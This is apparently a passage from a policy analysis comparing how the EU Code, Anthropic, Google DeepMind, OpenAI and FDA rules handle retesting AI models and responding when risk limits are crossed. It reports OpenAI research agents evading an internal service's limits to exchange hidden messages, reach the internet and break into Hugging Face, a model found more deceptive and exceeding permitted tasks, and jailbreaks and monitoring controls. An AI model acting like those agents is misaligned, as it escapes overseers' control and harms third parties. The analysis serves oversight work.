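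The Code is much more exact about incidents that have already caused harm. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Code sets no numerical deadline for a published jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone.

The six-month rule does set a date, but developers can skip the update in three situations:

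- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (the tools and access it has) have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model under the Code's criteria.

The exception for unchanged models is hard to justify, because their users' requests can still shift without anyone noticing. The developer would still have to act on the events in Measure 7.6, but only if it found out about them. The rule also covers only a developer's most capable models. If a company released a stronger model every five months and kept selling the old ones, the six-month deadline might never apply to any of them.

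Outsiders may notice problems that the developer misses. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor models after release, for example through user feedback, bug bounties or searches of public forums and known malware. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This measure may be the Code's best protection against a developer that doesn't look hard for problems, although "adequate" is open to interpretation.

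### What the developers promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its Risk Reports cover every public model and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. These include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Each Risk Report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report came six months after the last, a model released the day after that date could go about seven months before a Risk Report covered it. Anthropic also publishes test results in "system cards" when it releases models, so outsiders would have some information in the meantime.

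Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between Risk Reports in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of runaway AI research than those it has already analysed. It has 30 days from that determination to publish the analysis. Staff may already have been using the model for some time when the 30 days begin.

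A Risk Report must include test results for each model it covers, but the policy sets no maximum age for those results, so Anthropic could reuse old ones for an unchanged model if it considered them still valid. Anthropic must still discuss how well its safeguards work, report noteworthy changes to them since the last report, and explain any decision since then to start using one of the riskier internal models.

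Google DeepMind uses a two-part test, rather than fixed dates, to decide when to retest a model. After a round of post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), the company compares versions of the model with the last one it fully assessed, looking at size, the kinds of input handled and scores on general benchmarks. It must reassess dangerous capabilities if the later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes this could materially undermine its case for the model's safety. Light versions of its early warning tests can help it judge the second condition.

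Comparing each version with the last one fully assessed prevents small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If five updates each raised a score by 4%, no single update would look important, but the fifth version would score 22% higher than the last one the company had fully assessed.

The test still depends on someone noticing an improvement, and a model might become much better at one dangerous skill while its general benchmark scores barely moved. The test also covers only gains in capability. An update that made a model refuse fewer harmful requests, as happened with GPT-3.5 in 2023, would not meet the first condition. Google DeepMind could still review its safeguards in that case, but the framework says only that the company "may" update its safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) after monitoring a released model.

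OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to capability levels. The company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, so publication depends more on new releases than on the age of existing models. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on the framework, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

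The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May. Its retesting rules closely follow the EU's Code, but the differences in wording give the company more freedom:

| | European Commission | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests | Developers "will" run them at appropriate trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
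| Every six months | The developer provides an updated report | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
| Exception for unchanged models | Covers capabilities, propensities and affordances | Covers only capabilities, and only if they have not "materially" changed |

If the hypothetical assistant gained access to payments but became no more capable, the company could use OpenAI's exception but not the Code's. OpenAI separately lists new uses that materially increase risk as a reason for an update, so it might well reach the same result as under the Code, but only after judging the increase material. OpenAI also describes the published text as a summary of its full framework under the Code, and that full framework may be stricter.

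OpenAI is changing its rules. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI then paused some of its work and kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company was still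 working on a framework to make this a rule.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages for releasing a model. The model starts in sandboxes, which are closed computer environments. OpenAI's employees then use it for practical work, and finally the public gets access. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model can't move to the next stage without a safety review.

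These reviews are tied to stages of access, so OpenAI has to reconsider a model at each new stage even if its weights have not changed. But public release is the last stage, and a tenfold increase in users after that does not automatically trigger another review. OpenAI relies on monitoring to find problems after release.

### Changes agreed in advance

For narrower systems, manufacturers might leave known faults unrepaired if every software update required a new approval. The EU's AI Act and US law on medical devices both let a manufacturer plan some changes at the start and make them later without a new approval.

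The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and phases them in later than its rules for general-purpose models. Providers must show that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, and again after any "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

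Suppose a provider sells software that ranks written job applications. If the original assessment covered yearly retraining on new applications and set the accuracy the software must keep, the retraining would not count as a substantial modification. If the provider later added a feature that scored video interviews, the software would probably need a new assessment, because the first one covered only text.

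The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and the result each must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

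For example, the maker of software that warns of sepsis might plan to retrain it on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The plan could require each new version to detect at least 85% of sepsis cases in a separate set of patients. A version that detected 88% with fewer false alarms could go straight into use, but one that detected 80% could not. Extending the software from adults to children would fall outside the plan and probably need a new submission.

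A plan like this works because the software does one task, so the manufacturer and the FDA can agree in advance on the test and the passing score. Nobody could do that for everything a general-purpose assistant might be asked, but the hypothetical company could do it for routine changes to its filter. Its plan might allow a new filter each week as long as the assistant answered fewer than 18 of 1,180 fresh harmful requests, the cut-off calculated earlier. Adding a tool or releasing the assistant in a new country would fall outside the plan and require a full retest.

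### When the world changes and the model doesn't

The manufacturer's actions trigger both rules, so neither would have required a retest of the Epic Sepsis Model just because a hospital in Michigan had different patients from the developer's. Separate duties to monitor products in use and report serious incidents have to cover such cases.

Among the rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission's Code deals best with changes outside the model. New uses, incidents with similar models and better testing methods can require an update even if the developer hasn't changed its model. The Code is weak on timing, because it sets no numerical deadline for responding to these events and its six-month deadline doesn't apply to unchanged models.

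Anthropic has nearly the opposite arrangement. Its Risk Reports are due whether or not the models have changed, so they should eventually cover new attacks and new uses. But both events that require an earlier analysis involve a more capable or riskier model. If someone published a universal jailbreak for an old model, neither would apply, and the analysis could wait for the next report. Anthropic does plan to keep looking for jailbreaks through bug bounties, red-teaming and intelligence about attackers, so it might fix the weakness long before then.

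OpenAI gives serious incidents and riskier uses as examples of reasons to update a report, but does not mention new methods of attack or testing. It may also run a light test if it suspects that a model's risk has changed, but it is not required to. Google DeepMind's rule seems the weakest of the four in covering outside events, because both of its conditions depend on the model having improved. Its framework provides for learning from incidents and from monitoring after release, but no outside event obliges the company to repeat its assessment.

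This weakness was already common in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and phrases such as "we may consider" lowered them. Two researchers did the scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

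The scores on matters related to retesting were mostly very low:

| Criterion | Companies scoring 10% or less | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| States how often it will test | 7 of 12 | Anthropic, 100% |
| Allows for improvements made after a model's main training | 7 of 12 | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% |
| Checks that safeguards still work | 6 of 12 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% |
| Tracks changes in risk outside the model | 10 of 12 | Google DeepMind, 50% |

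Changes outside the model include more skilled attackers and a fall in the cost of bringing out a model's abilities. Only Google DeepMind and Meta scored above 10% for tracking these changes. Google DeepMind did so because its framework at the time referred to information from outside its model tests, including its own progress in speeding up AI research. Google DeepMind promised to consider such information but did not set a date or event that forces a retest, so the promise is compatible with the weakness of its current rule.

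Some companies committed to a schedule. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Microsoft's rule is sensible because these improvements can make even an unchanged model more dangerous.

The researchers scored only what companies promised in their frameworks. A company may test more often than its framework requires, or break its promises. Some of the scores also involved subjective judgement. But a customer or regulator who has to rely on the published rules would have learned very little about when most of these companies would test again.

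### Schedules that disappear

Anthropic received its 100% for testing frequency because version 2.2 of its policy set both a compute limit and a time limit for tests. Version 3.4 no longer has that schedule, although Anthropic still has dates for its Risk Reports. Google DeepMind has also dropped the compute and time intervals in its first framework, so the industry has lost two of its clearest retesting schedules.

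Anthropic said it lengthened the time limit from three months to six in its 2024 revision because the shorter one "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough testing and better methods. This is a reasonable argument for a longer interval, but not for removing the compute limit. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic describes the February 2026 revision only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate summary.

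Outsiders often can't tell from a company's own account which promises have changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with the companies' published changelogs and announcements. He compared 12 pairs of successive versions, promise by promise. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, who had to act, how strong the obligation was or what would trigger it. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's account would know that the promise had changed, and in which direction.

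Eight of the pairs came with such an account and contained 392 material changes. By this standard, the accounts failed to identify 64% of those changes. In about half of these cases, the account at least mentioned the kind of promise that had changed, for instance by referring to new safeguard requirements. The accounts omitted the other half, 30% of all the material changes, even in general terms. The remaining four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no account of its revisions.

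Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the companies' changes to existing promises weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. The accounts did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a promise. Google DeepMind's latest revision, however, strengthened more promises than it weakened.

Zhu puts rules about when to test in the same category as capability thresholds, and finds that numbers were repeatedly removed from promises in this category. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold for AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The newer text refers only to acceleration "from historical rates", although the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". A number in a test schedule is just as easy to remove, and removing it matters more because without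 a date nobody can show that a test is overdue.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A system based on Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Other Claude models often disagreed with him about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. The result also depends on how finely the text is divided. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual promises, the share that the accounts failed to identify fell from 64% to 49%. He doesn't claim that the companies meant to hide anything, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

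The law does little to prevent this. California requires large developers to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule with a general description. Zhu wants developers to list every material change and its direction, or to publish a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its revisions, but not for the rewrite from version 2.2 to 3.0.

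If the hypothetical company moved from quarterly to yearly tests, it could write "we have updated our testing schedule to allow more thorough assessments". With growth of 10% a month, a harmful-answer rate of 1% could rise to 3.1% between yearly tests, compared with 1.3% between quarterly tests. Customers would need to see both intervals to work this out. The EU's AI Office receives signatories' revised frameworks within five business days of their confirmation, so it could make the comparison without a new law.

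## What should follow when a tolerance is crossed

A company that retests on schedule still has to decide what to do with a bad result. Suppose the hypothetical company sends its assistant 1,180 new harmful requests and gets 27 harmful answers, a rate of 2.3%, which is over the 2% tolerance. The company could check the test for mistakes, take the assistant off the market, or do something in between.

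### The possible responses

The table lists the responses from weakest to strongest.

| Response | What it can fix | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Nothing by itself, but it can reveal a faulty test or the cause of the rise. | Nothing directly. |
| Retest in part or in full | Nothing by itself, but it gives a better estimate and may reveal other weaknesses. | Nothing directly. |
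| Restrict access | Harm that comes from particular users, tools or kinds of request. | Some people lose features they were using harmlessly. |
| Repair | The weaknesses that the developer has found. | The assistant may refuse more harmless requests or develop new faults. |
| Roll back | Harm caused by an update. | They lose the update's improvements, including any better safeguards. |
| Withdraw | All further harm from copies that the developer controls. | Everyone loses the assistant. |

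A retest alone does not reduce risk, because the assistant keeps answering requests while it is under way. If the assistant receives 100,000 harmful requests a month and answers 2.3% of them, it would give about 1,150 harmful answers during a half-month retest. If a new jailbreak had raised the true rate to 10%, it would give 5,000, which the company estimates would lead to 50 frauds or injuries. Similarly, recalculating a bridge's load rating protects nobody until the owner posts a weight limit.

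A retest can help the company choose a stronger response. If the fixed set of 1,000 requests still gives a rate of 1%, the assistant has probably not changed and its users or attackers have, so rolling back the last update would achieve little.

Restricting access works best when the harm is concentrated. When three in ten harmful requests came in the language that the assistant handles badly, that language accounted for 1,650 of the 2,000 harmful answers a month. If the company disabled the assistant in that language and everyone repeated their requests in another, where it answers only 0.5% of harmful requests, the total would still fall to 500. But people who used the disabled language for ordinary purposes would lose the assistant too.

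A repair may fix only the fault that someone noticed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in the company's research systems misused an internal service for downloading software. They used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had given them neither a message board nor internet access. By 4 July their activity had crashed the service. The security team blocked one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online, and within days they broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders handling the crash didn't know about the message board. The repair did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways around the service's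 limits.

Rolling back to an earlier version can bring back old problems. A business that returned from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to the March version would have regained working code but also become more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Withdrawal is feasible, at least for models that run on servers the developer controls. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. This weakens the objection that a leading model is too important to switch off once it is in wide use. Since a government forced the withdrawal, though, it doesn't show that a company would remove a profitable model because of its own test results.

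Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights. The developer can take down the download page, but it can't delete other people's copies, add a filter to them or see what their owners ask. OpenAI could quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in because it had never released them. A developer of an open-weight model has to apply its tolerance before release, and it needs a wider safety margin because most of the stronger responses won't be available afterwards.

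### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the source of the six-month reporting rule for general-purpose models, deals with unacceptable risk in Measure 4.2. Developers that sign it may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer must take appropriate measures before proceeding:

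- It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, "as necessary".
- It must add safeguards or security measures.
- It must identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable.

Measure 4.2 requires a new assessment in addition to the other measures, so a developer can't comply by retesting alone. But under the words "as necessary", the developer can choose anything from a small restriction to a full withdrawal. The requirement to act before proceeding suggests that it should stop offering the model until it has finished these steps, but the option of restricting access suggests that it may keep serving some customers. The measure also sets no number of days for any of the steps.

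The developer decides whether the risk is unacceptable, using criteria it wrote, but regulators have some power to overrule it. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Code also lists ways to make it easier to restrict a model later. A developer can give vetted users access first, expand access gradually as monitoring results come in, and keep the weights private at the start. If the hypothetical company had let only a few hundred businesses use the assistant's payment feature, it could switch the feature off with much less disruption than after a general release.

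### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI responded

When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, Google DeepMind tested more often and introduced safeguards faster, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of several developers' safety practices. This is one of the mildest responses, but it seems reasonable because the model had not reached the critical level. It would be too weak for the assistant at 2.3%, which has no margin left.

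OpenAI did much more after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company lists several steps:

- It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
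- It required stronger isolation for research work that runs untrusted code.
- It extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

These measures mainly affected OpenAI's own researchers. The incident didn't interrupt its products, although some of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests. If that result holds in ordinary use, restricting the research systems was better targeted than withdrawing the product would have been.

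Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have passed a level of risk at which OpenAI's published rules called for a pause in development, but OpenAI did not classify those models as "Critical" for hacking, its highest level. It first gave that classification to a different model, GPT-6 Astra, on 1 September. Even under a binding rule, somebody would still have to decide whether a model had crossed a limit.

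Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused any work with the model that didn't meet its new security standard. After further tests confirmed the level, OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards for release instead of abandoning the model. Astra had crossed a capability threshold, which calls for better safeguards but not necessarily for withdrawal. The assistant's 2% limit is a safeguard threshold, so crossing it would leave less reason to keep the product on the market.

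OpenAI also held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision is good evidence that a company can stop a release by judgement, without a fixed limit. But outsiders don't know what the bar was, so they can't tell whether OpenAI will apply the same one next time.

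### The case for a binding limit

A company that waits for a bad result before deciding how to respond has to decide while worrying about customers, competitors and perhaps a launch date. If it commits to a particular response beforehand, employees who want to stop don't have to argue for it under that pressure, and outsiders can check whether the company kept its promise.

Anthropic's experience offers some support for this. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, consisted of "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these filters in May 2025 as part of a set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic gave the policy this credit in the announcement that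 replaced many of the old commitments, so it had little reason to exaggerate their benefits.

Zvi makes a related argument in two posts about the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes the old safety levels as a way to force Anthropic to keep a difficult promise or admit that it hadn't. A company that only has to convince itself that a model is safe can always do so if the release matters enough. Zvi also worries that Anthropic will no longer be able to pause in practice. This is a serious concern for any developer, because a company that has never planned how to withdraw a model may find that its customers' systems can't work without it.

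### Why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic gave three main reasons.

The company found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with human participants might have settled the matter, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

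Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". If a rule requires an impossible safeguard before a company can move on to more capable models, it in effect bans the company from doing so.

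A strict rule can also lead a company to measure less honestly. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, counts it as an advantage that Anthropic's new Risk Reports don't automatically block anything, because their writers have less reason to play down the danger.

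False alarms are a further objection to withdrawing the assistant after every alarm, because even a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the assistant crosses its tolerance in one month out of 24, and a monthly test with that false-alarm rate catches 90% of crossings. In 1,000 months there would be about 42 crossings, of which the test would catch about 38. In the other 958 months it would raise about 48 false alarms. Only about 44% of alarms would be real, so most withdrawals would be mistakes.

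Anthropic's central argument is that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Fortune (2025) reported a similar reservation at OpenAI, which said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a comparable one.

The strength of this argument depends on how many harmful requests would move to a rival and how often the rival would answer them harmfully. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, and the company withdraws it when its harmful-answer rate reaches 3%, or 3,000 harmful answers a month. If 60,000 of those requests move to a rival with a rate of 5%, the rival also gives 3,000 harmful answers, so the withdrawal doesn't reduce the total. If the rival's rate is 1%, the total falls to 600. A company that uses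 this argument to keep its assistant on the market should therefore publish estimates of the share of requests that would move and the rival's rate.

Some harms won't shift to a competitor's system when a company restricts its own. If an agent with access to customers' bank accounts starts making wrong payments, switching off its payment access stops them. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for dangerous knowledge that several models already provide than for mistakes made by one company's product.

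### How much did Anthropic give up?

The old commitment was less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In his other post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that this clause was written for emergencies. Under the new policy, Anthropic may reach a dangerous level of ability before anyone else and still continue. He thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on in important decisions, and that this will make future agreements between developers harder. But he credits the company for announcing the change openly, since it was not going to keep the promises.

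Williams and Freund were initially negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the escape clause, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last because it is honest, and they value the regular Risk Reports and published safety goals that came with it. Anthropic also kept its existing ASL-3 protections. They still expect the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and they fear other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra transparency.

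Their case for honesty is convincing, but it only supports dropping promises a company can't keep. It gives the hypothetical company no reason to avoid a binding limit on the assistant. The company can measure the assistant's harmful-answer rate, and it can afford to restrict a language or a payment feature and can later lift the restriction. None of these advantages apply to a limit on future abilities that would require security measures nobody has invented yet.

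### Making the retest compulsory

A compromise is to require a retest when a tolerance is crossed but leave the response to judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works roughly like this before a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and can recommend deeper tests, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The compulsory part of such a rule takes little effort and deals well with false alarms. If the company repeats its test with 1,180 new requests and gets a second alarm, the chance that the crossing is real rises from 44% to about 93%, assuming the two tests' errors are independent. Two alarms are therefore a much better basis for withdrawing a product than one.

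A company could abuse the rule by retesting until it gets the result it wants. If the true rate is 2% and each test has a 10% chance of missing it, at least one of three retests will look acceptable 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The company should decide in advance how many tests to run, and combine all the results instead of relying on the latest one.

The bigger weakness is that the risk continues until someone acts. In the earlier cost example, an ordinary crossing did $2 million of harm a year, or about $38,000 a week. If an alarm has a 44% chance of being real, each week of waiting costs about $17,000 on average. The company should immediately impose any restriction that would stop the harm and cost less than that per week, and wait for the retest before doing anything more expensive. For a severe jailbreak that did $50 million of harm a year, a restriction costing up to about $420,000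 a week would be justified.

OpenAI now uses a stricter rule for its own research. When its monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People still make this decision, but OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. It calculates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

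OpenAI applies the same principle over longer periods. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers can't proceed with their work until it meets the new requirements, however long that takes. Such a rule is easier to accept for research than for a public product, because a false alarm delays an experiment but doesn't cut off customers.

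The hypothetical company could adapt this rule by matching the automatic response to the size of the problem. An alarm might immediately suspend payments and service in any language with an unusually high harmful-answer rate, and start a retest due within two weeks. If the retest confirmed the crossing, or if nobody finished it in time, the restrictions would stay and the company would have to repair the assistant, roll it back or withdraw it. Managers could still lift the restrictions, but they would have to publish the measured rate and their reasons.

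Who made that decision would also matter. Anthropic's new policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, to approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors' risks played a major part in the decision to proceed. Zvi would require their approval for any substantial increase in capabilities. A smaller company without such bodies could at least give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the assistant's sales.
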